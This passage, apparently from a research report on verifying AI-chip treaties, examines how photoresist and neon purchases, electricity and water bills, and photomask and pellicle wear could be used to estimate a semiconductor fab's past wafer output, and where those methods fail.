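An inspector estimating output from emissions would not get that accuracy. The software starts from a fab's own practices, including how often it cleans its machines and how much gas it captures or recycles, and an inspector may know none of these. If a fab upgraded its treatment equipment to destroy 95 percent of its waste gas instead of 90 percent, its emissions would halve with no change in output.

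### From a year's purchases to a number of wafers

Suppose a fab bought 13,000 liters of photoresist in a year, about what the OECD's large modern fab would use. The table below converts this into finished wafers. Resist per coat ranges from Li and colleagues' figure for thin resists to the OECD's figure for less modern large fabs. The number of coats is the 80 to 116 exposures estimated earlier for a 7-nanometer wafer made without EUV, plus up to 5 percent for wafers that the fab strips and coats again. The ranges for purchases, stock and undispensed resist are assumptions, with stock changing by up to one month's supply.

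| Input | Low | Middle | High | Finished wafers if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases (liters) | 12,870 | 13,000 | 13,130 | 83,000–85,000 |
| Stock used up during the year (liters) | −1,080 | 0 | 1,080 | 77,000–91,000 |
| Resist never dispensed | 1% | 3% | 10% | 78,000–86,000 |
| Resist per coat (milliliters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 42,000–252,000 |
| Coats per finished wafer | 80 | 100 | 122 | 69,000–105,000 |

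The middle values give an estimate of 84,000 wafers. Uncertainty about resist per coat alone gives a sixfold range, far wider than that from any other input. If the errors in every input were as large as possible and all pushed the estimate the same way, it could be as low as 29,000 or as high as 350,000.

The balance would be much more accurate if the fab's recipes survived. If both the resist per coat and the number of coats were known from them to within 5 percent, the combined error would fall to about 11 percent, assuming the errors are independent. A longer period also helps, because only the stock at the beginning and end matters. A month's supply is 8 percent of one year's purchases but less than 1 percent of ten years'. Over a decade, the combined error would then be about 8 percent, not far from the 5.2 percent at Trawsfynydd.

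That estimate would cover all the fab's wafers, whatever chips they carried. It also requires purchase records for the individual fab, because a company's total may be too large to be useful. According to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025), TSMC's annual capacity exceeded 16 million 300-millimeter-equivalent wafers in 2024. The 84,000 wafers in the example are about half a percent of that, so a 1 percent error in the figure for the company's resist use could hide all of them.

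### Neon and the effect of recycling

DUV lasers need regular supplies of fresh gas, but gas purchases are an unreliable measure of how many pulses the lasers have fired, because a fab can clean and reuse the neon. Neon makes up more than 96 percent of the mixture, according to *Excimer laser gas usage reduction technology for semiconductor manufacturing* (Mizoguchi, Yashiro and colleagues, 2017). It takes part in no lasting chemical reaction, and the memory maker SK hynix explains in describing its recycling system that the laser leaves it unchanged. Used neon therefore carries no trace of how many pulses it served.

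Fabs had strong reasons to use less neon once trouble in Ukraine, a major producer, disrupted supplies. According to Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton launches "Neon Gas Rescue Program" to address shortage*, Gigaphoton offered control software in 2015 that cut neon use by 25 percent on ordinary DUV lasers and by up to 50 percent on the lasers for the most advanced DUV scanners. A recycling system planned for 2016 would recover up to half of the gas still used. A fab that got the full benefit of both would buy a quarter as much neon for the same number of pulses.

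Recycling can also take place outside the fab. Photonics Online describes factories that bottle spent gas, still more than 95 percent neon, and return it to the supplier for reprocessing. An inspector would have to subtract this returned gas from the deliveries. Samsung, which had imported all its neon, planned to switch to recycled gas after the price soared in 2022, according to Design & Reuse. Its recorded imports would then fall even if its scanners were used more.

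A single process change can end the connection between helium purchases and wafer output. Gigaphoton's lasers once used 80,000 to 160,000 liters of helium each per year to flush the optics. Photonics Media's *Gigaphoton Develops Helium-Free Laser Purge Process* (2014) reports that the company then found a way to use nitrogen instead. Nitrogen is so common in fabs that purchases of it would reveal very little about the lasers.

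### Which chemicals point to advanced chips

Some materials are more informative because ordinary fabs have less need for them, or none. EUV photoresist is the clearest example, since only a fab with an EUV scanner needs it in production. Another example is the rinse that stops very fine lines of resist from collapsing as they dry. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS Release Mapping from Semiconductor Manufacturing Photolithography Processes* (2023), written by chipmakers and their suppliers, explains that EUV patterning with the usual water-based developers is essentially impossible without such rinses. Older lithography needs them only sometimes.

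Chip production uses little EUV resist. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 20 EUV exposures, so it would need 10 to 30 milliliters at 0.5 to 1.5 milliliters per coat. A hundred thousand wafers would need 1,000 to 3,000 liters, or roughly 260 to 790 one-gallon bottles. An inspector could plausibly account for every bottle, but someone could also smuggle in the whole supply in one truck.

Few companies could provide that supply. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold about 90 percent of the EUV resist market, according to QYResearch figures cited in Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share at 95 percent for high-end EUV resist and more than 70 percent for all photoresist. If the three companies and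 the Japanese government cooperated, inspectors could compare a fab's purchases with sales records that the fab does not control.

Purchases of EUV resist can't help estimate the output of Chinese AI chips made entirely with DUV. The fabs that make these chips use resists for 193-nanometer light, and TrendForce reports that the fabs depend almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for these resists. But fabs use the same class of resist for chips from 7 to 65 nanometers, so a delivery could be for AI accelerators or for far simpler products. The supplier might know more about the intended use, because resist makers sell distinct formulations and may help a customer adapt one to a particular layer.

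Customs records are another source outside the fab's control, but their broad categories limit their value. According to a market study listed by MarketPublishers, semiconductor resists made up only 44.64 percent of photoresist sales in 2024. The rest goes into products such as displays and circuit boards, so one could infer little about fabs from a national import total for "photoresist".

Trade disputes can make the records more detailed. When Japan removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners in 2019, photoresist was the first semiconductor material it restricted, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments*. Export licenses normally require the seller to name the buyer. In September 2026 China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that fabs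 use to deposit thin films. Japan leads production of the ultrapure grade, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. To collect the deposits, customs officers need to know each shipment's manufacturer and value. But the deposits also give importers a reason to mislabel shipments or route them through another country. And because both logic and memory fabs use dichlorosilane, inspectors could not isolate AI chip output even with perfect records of its purchase.

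### How a fab could distort the balance

Photoresist expires too quickly to stockpile for long. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that high-end resists last only three to six months, so a fab could not buy several years' supply before an agreement began and then use it unrecorded. Neon does not expire, so a hidden stock could last much longer.

Domestic suppliers are harder to account for. According to TrendForce, Chinese companies made around 10 percent of the photoresist that China used in 2024, and the country aimed for 40 percent by 2026. An inspector who had only import records and assumed they covered 90 percent of supply, when they covered 60 percent, would underestimate output by a third. The error would be smaller for the most advanced resists, because Chinese companies have been slower to replace imports of those.

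The simplest deception would be to overstate how much resist each coat uses. A fab could hand over honest invoices but claim to dispense 3 milliliters per coat when it used 1.5, which would halve its apparent output. It could make the claim look true by setting its machines to 3 milliliters on the day of an inspection. An inspector would have grounds for suspicion, because advanced resist is expensive and fabs try hard to use less of it. But proof would have to come from older recipes or from maintenance records that show how the dispensing pumps were set.

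Overstating the amount used per wafer is harder to do consistently across many materials. A fab that claimed to use twice as much resist as necessary would also have to explain why its purchases of developer, slurry and blank wafers matched a higher output. The blank wafers would be especially hard to explain because each finished wafer starts as exactly one blank, though fabs also use some blanks for testing.

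### The contaminated photoresist at TSMC

An incident in 2019 showed that a fab can connect one batch of chemical to particular wafers. On January 19, TSMC discovered contamination at Fab 14B in southern Taiwan, only after wafer yield had fallen below normal. TSMC (2019) explained that the supplier had treated one component of a photoresist batch abnormally, which created a foreign polymer. The polymer damaged wafers on the 12- and 16-nanometer lines.

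By February 15, less than four weeks after the discovery, TSMC had finished assessing all the affected wafers and decided to scrap more than it had first planned. It expected the incident to reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. TSMC did not describe how it identified the wafers, but it almost certainly needed records of which machines used the batch and which wafers passed through them. An inspector with the same records could count the wafers coated from each bottle without assuming a volume per coat.

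Outsiders learned much less. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites media reports of 10,000 to 30,000 affected wafers, none of which TSMC confirmed. TSMC recorded an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, about $110 million. Divided among 30,000 wafers, the loss is about $3,700 each and the missing revenue about $18,000 each. The revenue figure looks too high for wafers of that generation, which suggests but does not prove that more wafers were affected than the press reported.

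The supplier could not have counted the wafers either. It would know which bottles came from the bad batch and where it had sent them, but only the fab knew how it had used them. TSMC also had a strong reason to trace the batch accurately, because it would have lost customers by shipping faulty chips. A fab hiding its output would instead have a reason to trace it inaccurately.

### Could chemical waste serve as a residue?

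Some of the chemicals might persist after they leave the fab. Many photoresists and related coatings contain PFAS, a large family of fluorinated compounds called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. In principle, PFAS could build up in a drain or in the mud downstream over a fab's whole life, as isotopic changes do in graphite.

Most photoresist never reaches a drain, however. Only 1 to 7 percent of the dispensed resist sticks to the wafer, and developer washes away about half of that, so 0.5 to 3.5 percent of the total enters the water at that step. The large share that flies off the wafer goes to an incinerator. The waste contractor's collection records may survive, but they would list drums of mixed solvent, not pure resist.

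Inside the fab, routine maintenance removes most deposits. According to an industry contact cited in the OECD guide, technicians clean coating equipment about once a month, or more often for thick resists, and change the supply filters every year. Exhaust ducts may stay in place longer. But the OECD guide describes the amount of resist expected to enter the exhaust as negligible, and the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium knew of no published information on how lithography PFAS behave there.

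Wastewater measurements suggest that PFAS discharge is a poor guide to wafer output. The consortium collected data from 26 fabs in the United States, Europe and Asia, and EMSNow reports that their discharges of the PFAS tested ranged from 0.002 to 13 grams a day. Differences in output alone can't explain a 6,500-fold range. Plumbing probably explains part of it, because some fabs send a PFAS-rich anti-reflective coating down the wastewater drain while others collect it for incineration. A fab could cut its discharge sharply by installing a new collection tank, without making fewer wafers.

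A sample taken outside the fence would be even harder to interpret. According to *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater*, PFAS found downstream of a fab may have come from more than one source. The standard laboratory method also misses PFAS polymers, including several of the coatings.

No one appears to have published an attempt to estimate a fab's past output from its chemical waste. The nearest work, *PFAS in semiconductor photolithography* (Dammel and Speed, 2024), presents a mass balance that follows lithography PFAS into each waste stream. The model was built for environmental purposes and starts from the amount used. To work backward from waste, researchers would need a fab with a known production history, samples from its drains and a record of every change to its waste treatment.

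Waste might be better at showing which processes a fab used than how many wafers it made. *Beyond Known PFAS*, a review of detection methods, describes electronics-factory wastewater containing 133 related compounds in 41 groups. If some of them came only from EUV resists or from the early EUV rinses, which relied on PFAS, finding them in a drain could contradict a fab's claim that it had never run EUV production. Makers of PFAS surfactants, which help resist spread evenly, have mostly replaced long-chain versions with shorter ones. The mixture in successive layers of sediment might therefore give a rough date, if no other factory nearby had made the same switch.

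## Can electricity and water use reveal a fab's past output?

Like chemical suppliers, the utilities that deliver a fab's electricity and water keep their own records. Electricity is also hard to stockpile, so deliveries closely match use. But a fab uses most of its electricity whether or not it is processing wafers, so a large change in output may cause only a small change in electricity use.

### The part of the bill that doesn't depend on wafers

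A simple model splits a fab's yearly electricity use, E, into two parts:

E = E₀ + e × L

An inspector would estimate output as L = (E − E₀) ÷ e, where L is the number of wafer layers (one wafer patterned with one photomask counts as one layer), E is the fab's total electricity use, E₀ is the fixed part of that use, and e is the extra electricity each layer takes.

*Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) attributes the fixed part of a fab's energy use to clean-room upkeep, air handling and chillers, and describes it as the larger part. SEMI, a chip industry trade association, estimates that processing equipment uses up to 44 percent of a typical fab's electricity, which leaves at least 56 percent for everything else. Some of the equipment's share is fixed too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* explains that pumps, purge gas and heaters keep running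 in idle machines because the next wafers may arrive at any moment and unstable conditions could spoil them.

The table below shows the effect on an imaginary fab that uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year at full output. The last two columns give the error in estimated output if the inspector's figure for E₀ is wrong by 10 percent.

| Fixed part (GWh) | Electricity at half output (GWh) | Error at full output | Error at half output |
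|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 650 | 4% | 9% |
| 500 | 750 | 10% | 20% |
| 700 | 850 | 23% | 47% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, given the shares above. In that fab, halving production reduces the electricity bill by only 15 percent.

An inspector can't safely borrow E₀ and e from another fab either. Pillai (2011), in *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs*, used 27 observations from industry surveys in 1997, 2007 and 2011. The least efficient fab used more than five times as much electricity per unit of output as the most efficient, where a unit was one square centimeter of silicon patterned with one mask. Electricity per unit fell by about 26 percent with each doubling of output, so a fab that made twice as much used about 47 percent more total electricity. Pillai could not determine how much of the drop per unit came from spreading a fixed load over more wafers, because the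 fabs with higher output also had newer equipment.

### Working backward from TSMC's totals

TSMC publishes enough data for a company-wide test. According to *A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environmental chapter of TSMC's 2025 sustainability report, the company used 30,990 GWh of energy that year, of which 92.8 percent was purchased electricity. It also used 127.1 million cubic meters of tap water. It reports using 34.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and 153.3 liters of water per wafer layer. Dividing either purchased electricity or tap water by its per-layer figure gives about 829 million layers.

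TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) gives wafer shipments for 2022 and 2023. TSMC reported 12.9 million wafers for 2024 and 15 million, rounded to the nearest million, for 2025. All these figures are in 300-millimeter wafer equivalents.

| Year | Electricity (GWh) | kWh per layer | Implied layers (millions) | Wafers shipped (millions) | Layers per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,080 | 27.7 | 761 | 15.3 | 50 |
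| 2023 | 23,220 | 40.5 | 573 | 12.0 | 48 |
| 2024 | 25,550 | 37.1 | 689 | 12.9 | 53 |
| 2025 | 28,770 | 34.7 | 829 | 15 | 55 |

An average of around 50 layers is believable for a company that makes both simple and advanced chips. But the agreement isn't evidence that the method works, because TSMC must have calculated the per-layer figure by dividing its electricity use by its output, so an inspector who had that figure would already know the output.

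A fairer test is to assume that electricity or water use per wafer stays the same from year to year, and to predict each year's shipments from the previous year's.

| Year | Predicted from electricity (millions) | Predicted from water (millions) | Actual shipments (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| 2024 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 2025 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 15 |

In 2024 and 2025, while the company was growing, both predictions came within about 3 percent. In 2023 demand for chips slumped and shipments fell by 21 percent, yet electricity use rose by 10 percent. The prediction from electricity was 40 percent too high, and the one from water 23 percent. Shipments lag production somewhat, but the number of layers fell even more steeply than shipments. A shift toward more demanding processes may explain part of the rise in electricity use, since TSMC reports that chips at 7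 nanometers and below grew from 53 to 58 percent of its wafer revenue that year.

This is a serious failure for an inspector, because a production history should reveal when output suddenly diverges from capacity. Almost anything that grows with the company can be used to predict output during years of steady growth.

Estimating E₀ from the same data doesn't work either. The 2022 and 2023 figures give a negative e, which would mean each extra layer saved electricity. The 2024 and 2025 figures give 23 kWh per layer and a fixed part of about 9,800 GWh, only a third of the total. The fixed part is probably too low, because the company was opening new fabs and the calculation wrongly attributes their fixed load to the extra wafers.

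A new fab can use a lot of water while making very little to sell. TSMC says that several new sites, most of them still qualifying their processes before production, accounted for about 20 percent of its tap water use in 2025. That is roughly 25 million cubic meters. Without these sites, the company's average would have been 122.3 liters per layer instead of 153.3. This drop is also about 20 percent, which implies that the sites added almost nothing to the layer count.

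### Could a meter on the scanners do better?

An EUV scanner uses a lot of electricity, and its use per exposure is well documented. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kWh per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E in 2025, down from 5.9 a year earlier. At the 220 wafers an hour that ASML planned for this model, the scanner would draw 1.2 megawatts. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* gives a maximum of 10.2 GWh per scanner per year, which averages almost the same. ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024) had earlier estimated about 1.3 megawatts for an EUV system, including the equipment that cools it and handles its hydrogen.

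TechInsights estimates that EUV scanners use only about 11 percent of a leading-edge fab's electricity. If every EUV scanner stopped, the fab's main meter would show a drop of about a tenth, and seasonal variation in cooling could easily hide a smaller change.

A separate meter for each scanner would be far more useful. At 5.5 kWh per pass, 10.2 GWh corresponds to 1.85 million exposures, or about 93,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. An inspector who overlooked the improvement from 5.9 to 5.5 kWh would be off by only 7 percent. But a scanner also has a fixed load, because it uses power while it waits for wafers.

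TSMC has begun to reduce that waste. Working with suppliers, it cut the scanners' instantaneous power draw by 44 percent, but it expects to save only about 8 percent of their yearly energy. The difference suggests that the lower setting applies only part of the time, presumably when a scanner has little to do. If so, old conversion figures are out of date, but the meter is now a better guide to activity because idle and busy scanners differ more in the power they draw.

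Only some fabs will have past meter readings. McKinsey advised that most fabs would benefit from installing meters on each machine or at least each module, which implies that many had no such meters. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the director of the consortium behind Pillai's surveys as saying that only a few fabs in the world measured their energy use accurately. That was years ago, and TSMC's measured savings show that it now meters at least some of its scanners. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes fitting instruments to chipmaking machines or their power systems to catch fabs that under-report production. Inspectors could do that only from the start of an agreement, so for earlier years they would have to rely on the fab's own meter readings, which its staff could have edited.

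### Who else has the data?

TSMC uses enough electricity to stand out to Taiwan's main supplier, the state-owned Taipower. S&P Global Ratings estimates that the company accounted for 8.4 percent of Taiwan's electricity use in 2023 and will reach 23.7 percent by 2030 (Taipei Times, 2025). Some of the data held outside the company may be very detailed, since TSMC took part in a program with Taipower and the economics ministry that matches renewable supply to each fab's demand in 15-minute intervals. Records like these could show when a particular fab started up, expanded or lost power.

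But Taipower may not know how to estimate wafer output from electricity use. In *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*, a statement from the Taiwan Climate Action Network, Chao calls on TSMC to give Taipower and the energy regulator its capacity and its electricity use per unit of production for each process. The request concerns climate policy, but an inspector would need the same numbers to estimate a fab's past output.

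Water data are available by location too. TSMC publishes its daily use at four science parks, citing Taiwan's Water Resources Agency: 98,000 cubic meters at Hsinchu, 62,000 in central Taiwan, 120,000 at Tainan and 19,000 at Nanzih. Over a year this comes to 109 million cubic meters, in line with the 108.9 million TSMC reports for its Taiwanese fabs. Several fabs may share a park, so the figures don't isolate any one of them. Outside auditors also spent four days at two Hsinchu fabs, inspected the water purification and wastewater plants, and interviewed suppliers and the operators of the wastewater treatment plant, according to a certification report from the Alliance for Water Stewardship (2025).

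The fab doesn't control any of these records, but the government might. In a country with state-owned utilities, a government that wanted to hide chip production could order changes to the utility's files as well as the fab's.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets countries use satellite and thermal imagery, among other means, to verify compliance. An analyst can count a fab's cooling towers and substation transformers in satellite images to get a rough upper limit on how much power the fab can use. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a fab using 1,000 GWh a year releases about 114 megawatts of heat.

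Measuring that heat from orbit is much harder than detecting it. The thermal sensor on Landsat 8, a civilian satellite launched in 2013, has a resolution of about 100 meters, so a large fab fills only a few pixels. Cooling towers release much of their heat as water vapor, so surface temperature is a poor guide to the total. Each image also captures only one moment. Even a perfect measurement of heat would be another measurement of E, with the same fixed load included.

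### Changes that would mislead an inspector

The electricity or water needed per layer can change without any attempt at deception. TSMC reports that its 3-nanometer process yielded 50 percent more wafer layers per kilowatt-hour in its second year of volume production than in its first. An inspector who used the first-year figure for the second year would underestimate output by a third. Chao notes a 60 percent improvement for the 5-nanometer process by its fifth year. Some of these gains may come from running the fab closer to capacity, which spreads its fixed electricity use over more wafers, rather than from better machines.

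Recycling further weakens the link between water and wafers. TSMC recycled between 85 and 90 percent of its process water in each year from 2021 to 2025. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would cut the fresh water a process needs by a third. TSMC's tap water total also excludes reclaimed wastewater, which met 18 percent of the Taiwanese fabs' needs in 2025. In 2026 a new plant was due to begin supplying one fab with 25,500 cubic meters of reclaimed water a day, so an inspector with only the tap water bills might think that fab had cut production.

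On-site power generation is less of a worry at present. TSMC generated about 25 GWh for itself in 2025, less than 0.1 percent of its electricity use. A secret fab that used 1,000 GWh a year would need forty times what TSMC generated. A gas-fired plant on site could supply this without appearing in any utility's electricity records, but it would need a large fuel supply and would be visible from above.

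Shared sites are harder to assess because one meter may cover several processes, each with its own value of e. TSMC used 305 process technologies in 2025. If an advanced layer takes twice as much electricity as a mature one, a site could replace 10 million mature layers with 5 million advanced ones, enough for about 60,000 wafers at 80 layers each, without changing its total electricity use.

### What the bills can establish

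Utility records are most reliable for showing whether a fab was running at all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down, and old electricity bills could be used to check past shutdowns. If a government said a fab closed in a certain year, bills showing several hundred gigawatt-hours of use the next year would contradict that claim. They wouldn't prove that the fab was making chips, because a fab on standby still has to keep its clean rooms running. Production also can't have started before the fab's electricity use first rose, because the machines need power.

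Electricity bills can also give an upper bound on a fab's past output. TSMC's lowest average electricity use in the past five years was 25.9 kWh per layer, in 2021. A fab that used 1,000 GWh in a year and was no more efficient than that could have processed at most 39 million layers, or about 480,000 wafers with 80 layers each. A fab that made advanced chips more efficiently could exceed this bound. Electricity use doesn't give a useful minimum, since TSMC's new sites show that a fab can use a great deal while producing almost nothing.

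With bounds this wide, an inspector could detect only a very large false declaration. Suppose the imaginary fab with a fixed load of 700 GWh ran at full output but declared half. It would have used 1,000 GWh instead of the 850 expected at half output, and its managers could attribute the extra 150 to old chillers or a new process under development. To challenge that explanation, an inspector would need evidence that doesn't depend on the fixed load, such as the fab's purchases of blank wafers.

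## Can photomasks and pellicles show which chips were made?

Each photomask is made for a single chip design, whereas a fab uses electricity, chemicals and light pulses on every kind of wafer. A wafer is normally exposed with each mask in a set only once, so the number of wafers exposed with any one mask is close to the number of wafers made of that product. This removes one source of error from the earlier estimates. But use leaves only a faint physical trace on a mask, and a fab can clean, copy or destroy the mask.

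### What a mask set can identify

A mask is a glass plate about six inches square. Light passes through gaps in a light-blocking film on a DUV mask, while an EUV mask reflects the light. The scanner projects the pattern onto the wafer at one-quarter scale. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some designs needed more than 100 masks before EUV arrived. That fits the earlier estimate of 80 to 116 exposures for a 7-nanometer wafer made without EUV, since each exposure generally needs its own mask.

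A complete mask set also reveals which process the fab used, since processes differ in how many layers they print with EUV. In a forecast for the chip industry, Jones (2018) listed no EUV layers for the first 7-nanometer processes, five for a variant that used EUV only for the connections between layers, and nine for a later version.

The size of the die on a mask quickly suggests which kind of chip it was used to make. A large AI die of 800 square millimeters nearly fills the scanner's 26-by-33-millimeter field, while a mask for a phone processor has room for several copies of the die. Some server processors are also large, so a firm identification would require a finished chip for comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories strip a chip one layer at a time and image each layer with an electron microscope. An inspector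 could match those images to the masks even if the fab had made the chips under a false customer name.

Advanced designs are also few enough to check individually. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, a mask set for a highly complex logic chip costs $10 million to $20 million, and the design may cost hundreds of millions. Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, concluded that these costs would limit how many products could use the latest processes. The costs would not deter a secret AI program, however. Spread over 10,000 wafers, a mask set adds only $1,000 to $2,000 per wafer.

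### Records from design to scanner

Making a mask creates records well before any wafer reaches the scanner. The chip designer releases the final pattern, and a mask shop converts it into instructions for a machine that writes the pattern with electron beams. For an EUV mask, the shop first maps the defects in the blank plate so it can position the pattern to avoid them. After writing the mask, the shop inspects it, repairs any defects and checks the repairs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* notes that mask shops have to archive their designs, and that some of the files are now several terabytes.

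| Stage | Likely record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design release | Final pattern and approvals | Chip designer, mask shop |
| Mask making | Order, defect maps, inspection and repair results | Mask shop |
| Storage and loading | Where the mask was and which scanner used it | Fab |
| Use | Accumulated dose, time in production, cleanings | Fab |
| Pellicle replacement | Pellicle deliveries and dates fitted | Pellicle maker, mask shop, fab |

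The record of a mask's accumulated light dose would be the most valuable for estimating output. A patent application that Samsung filed in 2006 describes tracking the total dose a mask has received to forecast when it will need cleaning. Dividing that total by the dose for one wafer gives the number of wafers, though any that the fab exposed twice or scrapped before they were finished would inflate the count. The masks for the product's other layers should give nearly the same number, so a fab that edited one mask's log would have to edit dozens of others to match.

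The fab may control most of this evidence, though. Chipmakers' own mask shops make most EUV masks, according to a former head of Samsung's mask development in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). An outside mask shop could provide a separate record of what a fab ordered, but such a record is least likely to exist for the most advanced chips.

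EUV masks have been rare. In a 2019 survey cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *2022 Survey* (2022), 11 companies reported 599,536 masks, of which 2,789 were for EUV. The number has since grown, but inspectors could still plausibly ask a mask shop to account for every EUV mask it had written, either by presenting it or by documenting its destruction.

### Who has to approve a mask change?

People may remember a design change even if someone deletes the files. An expert with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The standard process leaves a paper trail with several layers of signoff, software enforces the approvals, and staff test the chips for anomalies.

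This is one person's account of normal commercial practice, and a government running a secret program could work differently. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted people. Even so, an undeclared AI chip would need dozens of new masks, and the designers, mask makers and scanner operators who handled them could all become witnesses.

Approvals offer much less protection against a fab that makes too many of a declared chip, because the fab would use masks it already had and would need no new design approved. To detect the extra wafers, an inspector would need evidence of how much the fab had used each mask.

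### How DUV masks age

The best-known trace of use on a DUV mask is haze, a deposit made mainly of ammonium sulfate. *Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze* (Zavecz and Kasprowicz, 2007) explains that haze forms when the scanner's light reacts with residues from mask cleaning and chemicals from the surrounding air and the storage container. Haze blocks some of the light, so the fab has to raise the dose to keep printing lines of the right width.

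Haze is a poor measure of wafer output because it depends so much on how masks are stored. Entegris' *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, a supplier's case study at the Taiwanese memory maker Inotera, reports that keeping masks in extremely clean, dry air let them print more than four times as many wafers between cleanings. Inotera had aimed for 20,000 wafers and raised its goal to 70,000. Haze can also keep growing while a mask sits unused. Cleaning removes haze, so at best it reflects use since the last cleaning.

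A different kind of damage comes much closer to reactor graphite. Many DUV masks use a film of molybdenum silicide to block light. In moist air, 193-nanometer light oxidizes the film, so its lines slowly widen. Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2013), in *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, an IBM patent, give the relation as

G = K × √D

where G is the growth in line width, D the total light dose and K a constant that depends on the film and the surrounding gas. Standard cleaning does not remove the growth. This makes it a cumulative record that a fab can't easily reset, with a known law connecting it to use.

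A mask's total dose can be converted into a number of wafers by assuming that each field on the wafer receives 30 millijoules per square centimeter. The mask pattern covers 16 times the area of the printed field, so the mask receives about one-sixteenth of that dose for each field, ignoring light lost in the lenses. Over 96 fields, the mask receives 0.18 joules per square centimeter for each wafer. The total dose of 100 kilojoules per square centimeter that Bartlau and colleagues used in their tests would represent about 560,000 wafers. If the lenses lost half the light, the mask would receive twice the dose per wafer, and the same total would represent about 280,000 wafers.

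Mask makers have worked to eliminate this growth, which is a problem for inspectors. Bartlau and colleagues found little or none in dry air, and in moist air one type of film grew about 2.5 times as much as another. Because dry air adds cost and can cause problems with static electricity, Yoshikawa, Inazuki and colleagues changed the film's composition to resist oxidation in ordinary humid air (*Photomask blank and manufacturing method thereof*, 2012). Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32 nm Node* describes a film whose lines changed by less than 1.5 nanometers after 100 kilojoules per square centimeter of exposure, and by less than 0.5 nanometers after six cleanings.

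Suppose the lines on a mask with such a film had widened by 1.5 nanometers over 560,000 wafers, and cleaning or measurement error could shift that figure by 0.5 nanometers either way. Because dose rises with the square of the widening, the inspector's estimate could be anywhere from about 250,000 to 990,000 wafers. A run of 50,000 wafers would widen the lines by only 0.45 nanometers, less than the assumed error. Unlike with graphite, the inspector would also need a measurement from when the mask was new.

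### Why EUV wear mostly counts cleanings

EUV masks wear out sooner than DUV masks, but much of the damage comes from cleaning. A particle on an unprotected mask can print the same defect on every wafer, so the fab has to remove it. Chen's review of published results, *Mask Contamination*, gives an ASML target of at most one new particle per 10,000 wafers. Micron more recently assumed one per 20,000, while SK hynix had earlier reported as many as one a day.

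Each cleaning slightly alters the mask. TSMC found that oxygen can pass through the protective ruthenium layer during cleaning and form silicon dioxide underneath, which makes the surface peel. Samsung found that a standard cleaning mixture could change the width of the mask's lines after as few as ten cleanings, and Micron measured changes after one. Chen estimates that a mask cleaned every 20,000 wafers and worn out after ten cleanings would last about 200,000 wafers, so a busy fab would replace it roughly twice a year. DUV masks last about five times as long. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*, a Micron mask manager says the company gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from one.

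Even if an inspector could tell from a mask's condition that the fab had cleaned it ten times, they would still need to know how many wafers it printed between cleanings. Ten cleanings would mean 100,000 wafers if the fab cleaned the mask every 10,000 wafers, and 200,000 if it cleaned the mask every 20,000. The total could be much lower if a particularly dirty scanner made more frequent cleaning necessary.

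### Pellicles as a count of wafers

Pellicles seem better suited to counting, because EUV light destroys them after limited use. Published lifetimes vary widely, partly because some come from tests of experimental materials. The table converts lifetimes in hours to wafers at 160 wafers an hour, the rate ASML gives for one EUV model. It converts lifetimes in days at 1,500 wafers a day, the rate used in Chen's estimate of mask life.

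| EUV pellicle | Reported life | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide, tested for a 400-watt source | 5 hours | 800 |
| Carbon nanotube, tested in scanner conditions | 13 hours | 2,100 |
| Pellicles considered by TSMC | 3–4 days | 4,500–6,000 |
| Carbon nanotube, Micron manager's estimate | – | Fewer than 10,000 |
| EUV pellicles generally, Fujimura's estimate | 1 week | 10,500 |

The test results in hours come from Chen's review. *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) cites the replacement interval for TSMC, which was reportedly reluctant to use pellicles costing more than $10,000 each. The last two estimates come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*.

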